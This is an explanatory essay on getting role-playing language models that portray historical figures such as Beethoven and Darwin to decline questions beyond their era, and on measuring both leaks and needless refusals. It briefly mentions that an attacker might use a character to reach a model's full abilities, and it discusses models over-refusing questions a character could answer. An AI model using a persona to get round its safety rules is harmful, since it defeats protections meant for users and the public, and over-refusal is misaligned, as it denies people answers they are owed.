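# Teaching language models that play historical figures to decline questions beyond their knowledge and era

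## What it means for a simulated historical figure to decline a question

A role-playing model is a language model prompted or trained to speak as a particular character. The character may be invented, like Lord Voldemort, or historical, like Cleopatra, Newton or Beethoven. The model has learned from text that runs almost to the present, but a historical figure died long ago, so a convincing portrayal has to leave out much of what the model could say.

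In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) asked several models playing Beethoven, who died in 1827, how to write a quick sort in Python. Quicksort is a standard procedure for putting a list in order, and Python is a programming language from 1991. Alpaca 7B, a small open model with a description of the composer in its prompt, answered the question. ChatGPT replied that it was not familiar with "this 'Python'", but then likened composing to arranging the elements in a "sorting algorithm", a phrase the question had not used. Shao and colleagues had trained their own model on protective scenes, which are dialogues in which someone presses the character about things it cannot know and it fails to understand. That model's Beethoven did not understand and asked for an explanation.

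Alpaca's reply is a leak because it reveals knowledge from beyond the character's knowledge boundary, the line between what the character could and could not know. The puzzled reply is an in-character refusal, in which the character expresses ignorance or puzzlement in its own voice and doesn't give the answer. ChatGPT's reply sounds like a refusal but still reveals a little knowledge of the subject.

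### Why a role does not remove knowledge

Developers build a language model by training it to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that prediction instils knowledge because a model can hardly continue a worked multiplication without the method for multiplying, or a chess game without the rules. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a lossy compression of text into the model's parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. It distinguishes memorising the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from knowing the fact, which the model can then express in wordings it never saw. This flexibility makes a model useful, and it also means that a user can get the same fact about Python by wording the question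 in many ways.

Assigning a role to a model does not remove what it knows. The prompt describes a character, and the model continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) call the underlying system a simulator and argue that its capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of every character it can produce. A model that can play both a composer and a programmer keeps its programming ability when it plays the composer. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the persona to a character in the author's story. An author who knows that water boils at 100°C can still write a character who says it boils at 50°C.

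The comparison with an author gives the model somewhat too much credit. Shanahan and colleagues think it behaves more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. The opening description is short, the conversation keeps adding to it, and a user can steer the model, deliberately or not, into a part its designers never intended. A technical question about Python pushes the model toward such a part, because programmers usually answer such questions in the text it learned from.

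The two main ways to assign a model a role are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting is easier. In *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026) give the example of telling a model that it is now a British nobleman and should answer elegantly. They report that such prompts produce the right surface style, but that personality and behaviour tend to slip over a long conversation. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which in this case show the character speaking. It needs a lot of role-specific data.

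A language model has parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and stores in its weights, and contextual knowledge, which it gets from the prompt, for example from a character profile. When the two conflict, models often ignore the context, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. A character profile creates an unusual version of this conflict. It implies that the speaker has never heard of Python or quicksort, but it doesn't contradict what the model knows about them. The model has to infer what the speaker wouldn't know for each question.

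Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect what information those numbers carry. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes that separate true statements from false ones. They found that prompting and ordinary persona fine-tuning changed what a model said in character, such as when it played Darwin in 1882 and denied all knowledge of DNA, but barely changed what its activations marked as true.

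A model's real ignorance comes from gaps in its training text. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose weights were frozen before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. If someone asked it who the champions were and it had no way to look anything up, it would name France, the 2018 winners, and it would not be acting. Developers of period-trained models take this much further by training them from scratch only on text written before a chosen date.

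### Character hallucination

Shao and colleagues introduced the term "character hallucination" in 2023 for cases where a model expresses knowledge that does not fit its character's identity and era. In their example, a person from ancient Rome is asked how to write Python and starts coding instead of being confused. They had GPT-3.5 score each performance on five qualities, one of which was character hallucination. A language model used to grade another model is called a model judge, and much of the research depends on such judges because human graders are slow and expensive.

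Later authors use the term for any reply that does not fit the character's identity, knowledge or era, so leaks are only one kind. *RoleBreak* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes an exchange in which a user asks Beethoven who the "Immortal Beloved" of his letter was. The model, speaking as Beethoven, replies that some believe it was Josephine Brunsvik and others Antonie Brentano. The question is well within Beethoven's knowledge. The reply fails because it has him report later biographers' guesses about something he knew himself.

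The word "hallucination" is a little misleading here, because it ordinarily means that a model confidently states something false or unsupported, typically because it lacks the fact. For example, small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies began making overconfident predictions about unfamiliar people as soon as they had learned facts about particular ones. In a leak, the model usually has the fact and states it correctly, but the character it is playing shouldn't know it. Tang and colleagues make the same distinction and note that retrieval, the common remedy of looking up documents and adding them to the prompt, often fails against character hallucination, which makes sense because the model isn't missing a fact.

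Han, Park and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that leaks come from knowledge and not from confusion. In *CHARM*, they tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They first asked each model, in character, whether it knew of a modern concept or a person from outside the character's world. The right answer was always no. Separately, they asked a factual question about the same thing, with five options that included declining to answer.

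GPT-4o gave the right "no" 91.3% of the time but declined only 18.9% of the concrete questions. The newer models declined more of the concrete questions, though still far too few. GPT-5.5 declined 45.2% of them and gave the right "no" 86.9% of the time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash declined 64.4% and gave the right "no" 94.0% of the time. So a model could deny, as the character, ever having heard of someone, and in another conversation pick out a correct detail of that person's life.

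Lucky guesses are a possible explanation, since the models could see the answer options. To check, Han and colleagues took the cases about outside people in which a model had denied knowledge and then chosen the factually correct option, and asked the question again with the model playing the person it was about. GPT-5.5 was right in 510 of 519 such cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 388. Only Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was right in about half of its cases (51 of 101). Guessing therefore explains very little for the stronger models. The exact rates of declining are less certain to carry over to ordinary conversation, where the correct answer isn't listed as an option.

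### Where a character's boundary lies

Dates are the most obvious part of a character's knowledge boundary, and they are enough to rule out a question about Python. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest rule, that a character knows about events before its death but not after it. But people are also ignorant of much that happened in their own lifetimes. A rubric in *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for interactive fiction, counts it as a flaw if a medieval peasant discusses quantum physics without any basis in the character's profile, or if a sheltered noble has street-smart survival skills.

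Questions that a simulated figure should decline can closely resemble ones it should answer. *Staying In Character* (2026) includes two test questions for Dr Seward, the asylum doctor in *Dracula*, about events in the same few months of the novel. One asks where his patient went after slipping away at night. Seward and his attendants found the man in the grounds of a deserted house, so he should give that answer. The other asks whom his friend Lucy imitated in private before her illness worsened. Lucy recorded this in her diary, but at that point in the novel nothing suggests that Seward has learned of it, so he should say that he cannot answer from his own knowledge.

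The phrase "at that point in the novel" matters too. Point-in-time role-play means playing a character at a stated moment of its life, ignorant of what comes later. A model playing Beethoven at 20 should not know of the Ninth Symphony, which he had written by the age of 55. Some designers deliberately move this boundary. *ArcANE* (2026) includes scenarios that place a character in another era, where the vocabulary and technology must suit the new setting.

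A model can also fail by declining a question that the character could have answered, which is called over-refusal. A model that responded to every question with confusion would never leak, but it would be useless for playing Beethoven. A scoring rule in *MOA* (2025) gives a score of zero for either over-refusal or a leak.

### How this differs from other refusals

Most public discussion of refusal by language models concerns safety. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sort refusals into those where a model cannot do what the user wants and those where it should not. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) draw a similar division in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* and build closely matched examples of it. A model cannot give the phone number of a person who does not exist, and it should refuse to give a real person's private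 number whether or not it knows the number.

A model playing Beethoven declines to explain quicksort only because Beethoven could not have explained it. The model itself can, and the explanation would do no harm. This in-character refusal protects the portrayal, whereas a safety refusal prevents harm, so the two call for different wording and tolerate different mistakes. A flat statement that the assistant cannot help is a perfectly good safety refusal, but from Beethoven it would be a failure even if it leaked nothing, because the user would be hearing from an AI system instead of the composer. Leaking a sorting routine makes the portrayal less immersive, while leaking a recipe for a poison may do much more harm. The two grounds for refusal can coincide, as when someone asks Beethoven how to make a modern nerve agent, and it would be unwise to rely on the portrayal instead of the safety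 rule in such a case.

In three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Son and colleagues found that knowledge-based and safety-based refusals shift the activations in much the same direction and differ mainly in the later layers. They did not study role-play, so how an in-character refusal would compare is a guess.

Declining in character also raises a question of honesty. Marks and colleagues consider an assistant whose developers want its instructions kept confidential. They predict that training it to profess ignorance would encourage a persona more willing to lie, and that it would do better to say openly that it cannot reveal them. Beethoven's "I do not understand" resembles the reply they warn against, but the character really would not understand, and the user knows that the model is playing a role. Marks and colleagues also point out that praising a child for bullying teaches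 bullying, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. By that reasoning, professed ignorance should be harmless in a clearly marked role, though this extends their argument to a case they do not discuss.

A real Viennese of 1820 had never heard of Python, but a model playing one has to recognise the subject in order to act as if it did not. According to Bai and colleagues, a model asked about a dated event must place the event in time, recall when the character died, and compare the two. It must then write a reply that shows no trace of these steps. Some replies get the comparison right but still reveal what the character could not have known. In an example from the same work, a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, is asked to name the 41st US president. It replies that it does not know, having died in 1962, and adds that if you had to know, it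 is George H.W. Bush.

### Who wants such refusals

Wang and colleagues list several uses of role-playing models, including non-player characters in games, tutoring and companionship. They cite a May 2025 industry report that the chatbot service Character.AI had over 25 million monthly users. Shao and colleagues add social science research, where simulated people are of little use if they all share a modern education.

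Some of these uses depend on the boundary more than others. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) describes a historical game set in Vienna that opens on 15 June 1936, in which the player tries to find out why someone shot the philosopher Moritz Schlick. The shooting took place on 22 June, so a passer-by who mentioned it on the first day would spoil the game. Human players enforce similar limits among themselves. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a Dungeons & Dragons session in which a bard starts talking about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. This breaks the pretence, and another player may well stop the game to discuss what is in scope.

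Not everyone wants a character to decline such questions. Tang and colleagues argue that users who ask a character about something beyond its knowledge often want the story to go on, and that a refusal stops it. Shao and colleagues, who set out to suppress modern knowledge, also see some promise in letting great minds of the past draw on everything a model has learned. Bai and colleagues leave the choice open. A user who asks Marilyn Monroe about current politics may want a character who knows nothing after her death in 1962, or may want Monroe's opinion of the news, and an instruction to play Monroe does not specify which.

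## Deciding what the character can know and how it should decline

Before writing a prompt or collecting training examples, a developer who wants a model to play Darwin should decide what Darwin knew. Testing depends on the same decision, because a tester has to know which answers go beyond Darwin's knowledge in order to count them. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows that writing this down helps. It contains 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter*, each with a note of what the character should and should not reveal at that point in the story. On 300 GPT-4 Turbo replies that people also graded by hand, model judges that saw the notes matched the human grades more often than judges that relied on their own memory of the books. A judge's unaided memory would presumably be worse for a minor historical figure than for these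 famous novels, which the models know well.

### Kinds of boundary

The simplest questions to rule out are those about events after the character's death, because comparing dates is enough to show that the character cannot answer. In one test question, Tang and colleagues ask the Hongwu Emperor, who ruled China from 1368 until his death in 1398, what goals he had for the Organisation of African Unity when it was founded in 1963.

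Point-in-time role-play sets the boundary at a moment within the character's life. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which happens years later. A model playing Darwin in 1858 would make the same mistake if it described the reception of *Origin of Species*, which was published in November 1859. Ahn and colleagues consider such questions harder than asking Beethoven about Python, because spotting the problem takes detailed knowledge of the story. A developer therefore needs a dated chronology of the character's whole life as well as the year of death.

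A character may not know about an event in its own time because it was somewhere else. Ahn and colleagues ask both Ron and Hermione, on the same Christmas, whether they saw Harry receive his Invisibility Cloak. Only Ron was there, so the right answers differ. For a historical figure, evidence of such gaps in knowledge comes from letters, diaries and libraries, and it is often patchy.

The limits set by a character's training and station are even harder to define. Tang and colleagues asked a model playing Herbert Simon (1916–2001) about the discovery of the muon neutrino in 1962. One method they tested produced the reply that Simon worked on decision theory and was not familiar with particle physics. That is plausible, but Simon could easily have read about the discovery in a newspaper. The limit is on the depth of his knowledge, since he might know that the particle exists but be unable to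 discuss its place in physical theory.

A short profile is a poor guide to what a character can know. Tang and colleagues describe Herbert Simon as a political scientist, economist, sociologist and psychologist, but he also shared the 1975 Turing Award, the leading prize in computing. A model that relied only on the profile might decline a programming question that Simon could have answered.

The specification also has to cover what the character knows, because some questions call for a correction instead of a refusal. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024) distinguish questions that mention something beyond the character's knowledge from questions that get a fact about the character's life wrong. They asked LLaMA3-8b, a small open model playing Beethoven, whether he remembered Karl Amenda teaching him the violin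 and viola. Amenda was a friend, and the teacher was a relative, Franz Rovantini. The model should have corrected the mistake, but it responded with fond memories of Amenda's lessons.

Researchers can assign a person to the wrong era even when they check their questions carefully. Zhang and colleagues had three graduate students discard faulty questions, but one that remained asks Martin Luther King Jr. whether he is the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python. Zhang and colleagues treat van Rossum as a man of another era. Python did come later, but van Rossum was twelve when King died in 1968, so he was a contemporary, though one King had no reason to have heard of.

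### A knowledge card for Darwin in 1882

A developer can record these decisions on a knowledge card, which lists each topic with its date, the evidence that the character knew of it, and a suitable response. Darwin in 1882, the year he died, is a good example because the study of heredity alone includes almost every kind of case.

Natural selection is the easy case, because Darwin published the theory in 1859 and should discuss it at length. The character should also keep Darwin's mistakes, such as his hypothesis of pangenesis. Fairbanks (2019), in *Mendel and Darwin*, describes this hypothesis, which Darwin put forward in a book of 1868. It held that units throughout the body cast off tiny particles called gemmules, which gather in eggs, seeds, sperm and pollen. The model would be over-refusing if it declined to discuss inheritance, and leaking later knowledge if it described genes instead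 of gemmules.

Gregor Mendel's work on peas is the most instructive case. He lectured on it in Brno in February and March 1865 and published it in 1866, sixteen years before Darwin died. Mendel owned German translations of Darwin's books and wrote notes in them. Scholars have debated for more than 50 years whether Darwin read Mendel or read about him, and Fairbanks's short answer is a qualified "no".

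Darwin owned Wilhelm Focke's 1881 survey of plant hybrids, which summarises Mendel's experiments. John van Wyhe's edition of Darwin's notes places the discussion of Mendel on pages 108 to 111 and confirms that the folded edges of those pages were never cut open in Darwin's copy, so he almost certainly did not read them. Fairbanks finds no credible evidence for the popular story that Darwin owned an uncut copy of Mendel's own paper, and suspects that the story grew out of Focke's book.

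The card should record that Darwin does not know Mendel's work, but not that he has never come across the name. He may have seen it in an 1869 book by Hermann Hoffmann that refers to Mendel. Darwin annotated the book and cited it in 1876, although he made no mark beside those references. The botanist Carl von Nägeli also wrote to both men about hawkweed in early 1867. Fairbanks finds no sign that Nägeli told Darwin about Mendel, but most of his letters to Darwin are lost.

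Darwin could still talk about the subject of Mendel's paper. *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics* recounts that the botanist Joseph Hooker told Darwin in 1864 about Charles Naudin's experiments with plant hybrids, which anticipated the essence of Mendel's results. Darwin replied, "I cannot think it will hold." He thought that hybrids return to their parents' forms as part of a wider law, by which crossing brings back the traits of distant ancestors. In 1868 he also described a cross whose offspring had either pure white or pure yellow flowers, with white more common. Fairbanks recognises Mendel's dominant and recessive traits in this, but Darwin could not explain it.

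If a user describes the pea experiments without naming Mendel, the Darwin character should respond with interest and with the doubts Darwin actually had. Many users will ask whether reading Mendel would have helped him. Radick (2023), in *That Darwin's Theory Would Have Become More Widely Accepted Immediately*, treats one popular version of that idea as a myth. The character can't settle the question, but it can ask what Mendel found and react to the answer.

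Darwin probably did not know of nuclein, though this entry is less certain. *Cell Chemistry in Miescher's Day* dates nuclein's discovery by the Swiss physiologist Friedrich Miescher to 1869. Miescher published the finding in German in 1871, and the material contained what later chemists named DNA. Darwin is unlikely to have come across it because Miescher's chemistry was far from his own work in natural history, but no evidence as strong as a set of uncut pages confirms this.

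Darwin could not have known about the last two entries. William Bateson proposed the word "genetics" in 1905, and James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix in 1953. Even here, a list of forbidden words could go wrong, because nineteenth-century writers already used the adjective "genetic" to mean "relating to origins".

| Topic | Date | Darwin's knowledge in 1882 | Suitable response |
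|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Published 1859 | Full | Answer at length, with Darwin's own errors about heredity |
| Mendel's pea experiments | Published 1866 | Apparently none | Say that the work is unfamiliar, ask about it, and discuss hybrids freely |
| Nuclein | Isolated 1869, published 1871 | Probably none | Ask what the substance is, and discuss cells as people understood them in 1882 |
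| The word "genetics" | Proposed 1905 | None | Ask what the word means |
| The double helix of DNA | Described 1953 | None | Fail to see what the question refers to |

A rule based only on the date of Darwin's death handles the last two rows correctly but gets Mendel and nuclein wrong. It would let Darwin explain the ratios in Mendel's peas because Mendel's paper appeared in 1866. It might also let him discuss DNA, because a program that looked up when scientists discovered DNA would find 1869. This matters, since DNA is an obvious thing to ask a simulated Darwin about, and researchers have already used it to test whether a model playing him hides its later knowledge.

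A developer could instead use the date when each finding became widely known. This works for Mendel's theory, which was mostly ignored until other scientists rediscovered it around 1900. But someone would have to choose a date for every topic, and a person may never have learned of an idea that was widely known in their lifetime. A date rule is still useful as a first filter to exclude what the character couldn't have known.

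No card can list every topic users will raise, so a workable one would combine a cut-off date, a chronology of the life, a description of the character's education and reading, and separate entries for the questions users are most likely to ask. Where the evidence is as thin as it is for nuclein, the developer has to pick a default. Marking that entry as uncertain would help keep a later tester from counting a defensible answer as a leak.

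### Ways of declining

Once a developer knows which questions the character cannot answer, the wording of the reply still matters. Zhang and colleagues show GPT-3.5 playing Isaac Newton, who died in 1727, and responding to a question that involves Marie Curie, who was born in 1867. The model denies that she was a scientist of Newton's time but reveals knowledge of her contributions to chemistry. Newton would never have heard of Curie, so he could not say when she lived.

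Zhang and colleagues applied this reasoning in their grading. They told the model judge that a good reply shows confusion or curiosity, and gave "I don't know about A because A is beyond my era" as an example of a wrong one. GPT-3.5 passed on only 25% of questions that went beyond the character's knowledge, while the best of the 21 models, LLaMA3-70b, passed on 65%. The questions concerned nine characters, seven of them historical.

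Bai and colleagues use a more lenient test, counting a reply as declining if it refuses or says that the character lacks the knowledge, even if the character explains that it died too early to know. The same reply can pass one test and fail the other, so the abstention rates from the two tests are not directly comparable.

The stricter standard makes sense for a name like Curie's, but it can be too strict when the user has supplied the date. If someone asks Newton about a discovery made in 1962, he can work out that it lies in his future without knowing anything else about it. He could not, however, add a detail that the question did not contain.

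The developer should also choose and state the setting of the conversation, because the same reply may be natural in one setting and a mistake in another. A Newton who has knowingly come back to talk to museum visitors can say that something happened after his death, but a Newton at his desk in Cambridge has no reason to expect questions from the future.

When the character is in its own time, puzzlement and curiosity are usually the safest replies. LLaMA3-8b was given only a basic instruction to play King and was asked about van Rossum and Python. It replied that it "must correct" the user, and that it was not the son of van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. This reply reveals nothing that wasn't already in the question, but King shows no surprise at the strange terms. When the same model was also given examples of good replies, its King said he was not familiar with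 "this Guido van Rossum you speak of". The second reply is more convincing because it treats both names as new.

However, total bafflement doesn't suit every unknown. Darwin knew what peas, hybrids and learned societies were, so a question about Mendel should make him curious, and he might ask where the paper appeared. He would recognize much less in a question about the double helix. Plainly admitting ignorance suits a character who understands the question but doesn't know the answer, as when someone asks Simon for the details of a physics experiment.

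A reply can also stay inside the story. Tang and colleagues' Narrator Mode adds narration around the exchange. Their Hongwu Emperor notes that the Organisation of African Unity came long after his reign, then compares its likely aims with his own efforts to unify China. The reply is more engaging than a refusal, but it would probably fail Zhang and colleagues' standard because the emperor knows what came after him.

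Stories also make it easy for the model to reveal an answer it should withhold. Bai and colleagues asked a model playing Marie Curie about the 46th US president. The model replied that she did not know and would ask her husband, who then told her it was Joe Biden.

The model can also step out of character and speak as an assistant. It might explain that Darwin could not have known about the double helix and offer to describe it separately. This breaks the pretence, which is undesirable in a game but may be worthwhile in a lesson. A pupil who hears only Darwin's puzzlement may not learn whether the question was silly or was about something discovered after his time. If the model does step out, it should do so openly. Some of the refusals in Tang and colleagues' examples break character by accident, as when Simon suggests that the user consult a physicist while supposedly still speaking as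 himself.

### Whether the character should decline at all

Bai and colleagues leave open whether a character should decline at all, but they say that a character that speaks about any period should answer as accurately as the model does outside the role. Two of the models they tested, Gemma-2-9b and GPT-4.1-nano, answered more than 97% of questions about US presidents while in the role, but their accuracy was about 8% lower than outside it, where it had been perfect. So letting a character answer everything does not ensure that the model behaves as intended.

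Shao and colleagues trained their models to suppress modern knowledge partly because they regard leaks as a security risk, since an attacker might use a character to reach the model's full abilities. They also suggest that great minds of the past might make good use of modern knowledge, but they did not test this. It is unclear how much of the historical figure's thinking would remain if the model simply supplied modern expertise in an old-fashioned voice.

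Tang and colleagues make the strongest case against refusing. In one of their examples, a user asks Beethoven about his recent collaboration with Mozart on a new symphony, and Beethoven apologises and says there was none. Tang and colleagues count this as a failure because the user wanted to write a story in which the two men worked together. Zhang and colleagues would presumably count it as a success because Beethoven corrected a false claim about his own life.

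Some measurements support Tang and colleagues' concern. They applied three refusal-based methods to Llama-3-8b and tested them on questions designed to provoke failures. The share of replies with character hallucinations fell from 59% to between 40% and 54%, depending on the method. But the story's coherence, at least as GPT-4 judged it, also fell, from 3.45 out of 5 to between 3.14 and 3.22. Tang and colleagues' claim about what users want is not based on a survey.

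Ahn and colleagues have much the same users in mind but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that fans who write new stories together want characters fixed at particular moments, and that a character who doesn't know its own fate is more absorbing. Someone waiting for a television adaptation may also want to avoid spoilers. Their argument isn't based on a survey of fans either. Both research groups may well be right about some users, since a person can want Beethoven to accept an invented symphony with Mozart and still not want him to explain plate tectonics.

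For a game or a history lesson, the designer can decide in advance what the character can know. In an open-ended chat service, the model could ask the user. Bai and colleagues suggest that models should seek clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, and it would often be enough to ask once, at the start, whether the user wants Darwin as he was in 1882 or a Darwin who has learned what happened since. The second Darwin needs a knowledge card too, because to react to Mendel's paper as Darwin might have, the model has to know that the paper would be news to him and that he had already doubted a similar result in 1864.

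## Building a test that counts both leaks and needless refusals

A knowledge card lists what a simulated Darwin should decline to discuss. A tester checks whether the model follows the card by asking one set of questions that Darwin could have answered and another that he could not, then counting needless refusals in the first set and leaks in the second. With only one set, a model that declines everything, or one that declines nothing, can get a perfect score.

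### Abstention rate, answer rate and conditional accuracy

Bai and colleagues define three measures that work for any set of questions. Suppose a model gives N replies. D of them decline, meaning that the character refuses or says it lacks the knowledge, and A of them supply an answer. Of the N − D replies that do not decline, C are correct. Then:

- abstention rate = D / N
- answer rate = A / N
- conditional accuracy = C / (N − D)

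The first two need not add up to one, because a single reply can count towards both. The Marilyn Monroe who says she doesn't know the 41st president and then names George H.W. Bush has declined and answered. A reply can also count towards neither, for instance if Monroe changes the subject. If B replies do both and E replies do neither, then:

abstention rate + answer rate = 1 + (B − E) / N

The overlap between declining and answering can be large. Bai and colleagues had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked them about US presidents. On questions about the years after the character's death, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, abstained in 18.7% of its replies and answered in 93.8%. These rates add up to 112.5%, so the model did both in at least 12.5% of its replies. A tester who recorded only the abstention rate would have concluded that the model withheld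 an answer in 18.7% of its replies, when it did so in only 6.2%.

Conditional accuracy is most useful for questions inside the boundary, where it shows whether playing the role makes the model's answers less accurate. It leaves out every reply in which the model declines to answer, so Monroe's correct "George H.W. Bush" does not count.

None of the three measures catches a leak in a reply that doesn't answer the question. When ChatGPT's Beethoven said he was not familiar with Python and then mentioned a "sorting algorithm", he declined to answer but still revealed knowledge from after his era. A tester therefore needs a fourth measure that counts replies revealing anything from beyond the boundary, whether or not they answer the question.

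### A worked example

The counts in this table are invented. Each model answers 100 questions inside the character's boundary and 100 outside it.

| | Always declines | Never declines | Useful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: declined | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Inside: answered | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Inside: answered correctly, without declining | 0 | 90 | 81 |
| Outside: declined | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Outside: answered | 0 | 100 | 15 |
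| Outside: declined and did not answer | 100 | 0 | 85 |

Outside the boundary, the useful model's abstention rate is 90% and its answer rate is 15%. These add up to more than 100% because five replies declined and then answered. Inside the boundary, the model over-refuses 10% of the time. Its conditional accuracy there is 81 out of 90, or 90%, the same as for the model that never declines. So it answered fewer questions, but its answers were no less accurate. The model that always declines has no conditional accuracy because it gives no answers to grade.

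If the tester used only the outside questions, the model that always declines would score 100%, ahead of the useful model's 85%. Counting good replies across all 200 questions is fairer and gives the three models 50%, 45% and 83%, but a model can still get half marks by declining everything. A harmonic mean fixes this because it is low whenever either success rate is low. If a is the success rate inside the boundary and b the rate outside it, the score is 2ab / (a + b), or zero if either rate is zero. The three models then score 0%, 0% and 83%.

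*Staying In Character* uses a version of this score, a harmonic mean weighted by the number of questions of each kind. Its test has 2,442 questions that a character from one of eight novels could answer and 1,944 that the character should refuse. Its proposed method gives each character a memory of only what that character could know. With part of that memory removed, the system correctly refused 93.1% of the questions it should have refused but correctly answered only 10.8% of the others. It therefore handled about 47% of all questions correctly, compared with 37% for a plain model with no added memory. The weighted harmonic mean ranks the plain model higher, at 37.2% compared with 17.8% for the reduced system. The complete system scored 73.3%.

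A single score can't show which way a model fails, however. One method that retrieved passages from the whole book scored 16.8%, almost the same as the damaged system, but for the opposite reason. It answered 66.4% of the answerable questions correctly but refused only 8.7% of those it should have refused. A developer would have to fix these two systems in opposite ways, so a test report should give both rates. *Time Travel Engine* (2026), which steers models towards a chosen era, also separately measures how much era-appropriate knowledge they retain and how much later knowledge they leak. How to weigh the two depends on the use. One leak can ruin a mystery game, but in a classroom, a simulated Darwin that won't discuss pigeons may be worse than one that occasionally mentions genes.

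### Leaks over a whole conversation

Even a low leak rate per question can make a leak likely over a whole conversation, because people ask a character many questions. If each question independently has a chance p of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in n questions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 20 questions at a 5% leak rate, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. At a 1% leak rate, it is still about 18%. To keep the chance of any leak in 20 questions below 5%, the model could leak on only about one question in 390.

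A small test cannot show that a model leaks on fewer than one in 390 outside questions. If a model doesn't leak on any of 100 such questions, its true leak rate could still be almost 3%, by the usual 95% standard, and at that rate it would have about a 45% chance of leaking at least once in 20 questions. A tester would need roughly 1,170 questions without a leak to show that the rate was below one in 390.

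These figures assume that every question is outside the boundary and that earlier replies make no difference. The second assumption is wrong for some models. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o, playing a historical character, factual questions about modern people and fictional characters. It declined 10.4% of them in separate conversations, but 80.6% when they first asked, in the same conversation, whether the character knew of the person. After replying that the character did not, the model mostly declined the factual question too, although Han and colleagues can't tell whether it was respecting the boundary or only being consistent with its earlier reply.

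Each test question should get a new conversation so that earlier questions don't affect the scores on later ones. Long conversations need a separate test. Leaks in them may well cluster, because a user who gets one surprising answer is likely to ask for more. For a given average leak rate, clustering would concentrate the leaks in fewer conversations.

### Choosing the questions

A model can do well on a test because the questions are easy. Ahn and colleagues found that only 57 (4.4%) of the 1,307 test questions from *Character-LLM*, the work that introduced protective scenes, concerned things outside the character's time. All 57 were about distant eras or other stories, like the question to Beethoven about Python. Most of the others, 856, asked about the character's own past. So the test shows a good deal about whether a model knows its character's life, but very little about whether it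 can avoid showing knowledge of what came soon after.

Questions close to the boundary are harder. Bai and colleagues asked models who was president in each of the 30 years before and after a character's death. A model that used the date of death as a strict cutoff would switch abruptly from answering to declining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model whose behaviour changed most, instead declined gradually more often for later years. Ahn and colleagues asked models playing characters from novels about later events in the same story, and even GPT-4o failed about half the time with ordinary prompting.

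The difficulty also appears outside role-play. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged whether statements were anachronistic and was right 95.0% to 99.8% of the time in the simplest version of the task. Its mistakes included borderline cases about photography, which became practical in 1839. The model wrongly treated photography as impossible for Presidents Taylor and Fillmore, who took office around 1850, but accepted it for John Quincy Adams, whose presidency ended in 1829. A model can therefore be accurate overall and still make errors in the decades that matter most for a historical character.

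Matched questions are a good way to test the boundary. A tester could ask Darwin in 1882 what happens when breeders cross two varieties of pea, which he could discuss. In a new conversation, the tester could then ask what ratio Mendel found in the second generation, which Darwin could not give. If the model declines both questions, it is probably reacting to the topic rather than the boundary. Other pairs could differ only in date, such as a question about the reception of *Origin of Species* put to Darwin in 1858 and again in 1860.

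Some questions belong in neither set. Ahn and colleagues include 1,248 questions with a false premise, such as asking Harry Potter why he was put in Slytherin, and the right reply is to correct the mistake. These questions need their own score, because counting the correction as a refusal or as an ordinary answer would distort both rates. Uncertain cases, such as whether Darwin knew of nuclein, are best left out of the totals.

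### Using a model as the judge

How much to trust a model judge depends largely on what it has to decide. Ahn and colleagues had pairs of people check the sample answers in their dataset. The two graders agreed 90% of the time on whether an answer fitted what the character knew, but only 32% of the time on how well it fitted the character's personality. Part of the gap arises because the first question had two possible grades and the second had seven. Even so, a model judge is unlikely to settle a question on which people disagree so often.

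Model judges also seem to do best with narrow questions. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini short definitions of declining and answering, with examples, and its labels matched human ones more than 95% of the time. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to score broader qualities, such as conversational ability. Those scores correlated with human scores at 0.63 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Newer judges may be better at this. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated with those of two human graders at 0.82 and 0.84, and the two humans' scores correlated with each other at 0.88. These studies graded different things, so the comparison is rough.

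*PersonaEval* (2025) is more pessimistic about model judges. It tests whether a model can tell from a dialogue which character is speaking, and reasonably assumes that a judge that cannot do this cannot grade the performance. It concludes that model judges are not yet "human enough" for the job, and that general reasoning ability helps them more than training on role-play does.

A judge should see the knowledge card so that it only has to compare the reply with the relevant entry. Otherwise, it has to work out the limits of the character's knowledge from memory, which is the task the role-playing model may have just failed. This is probably why, in Ahn and colleagues' comparison, judges matched human graders more often when they had notes on what the character knew.

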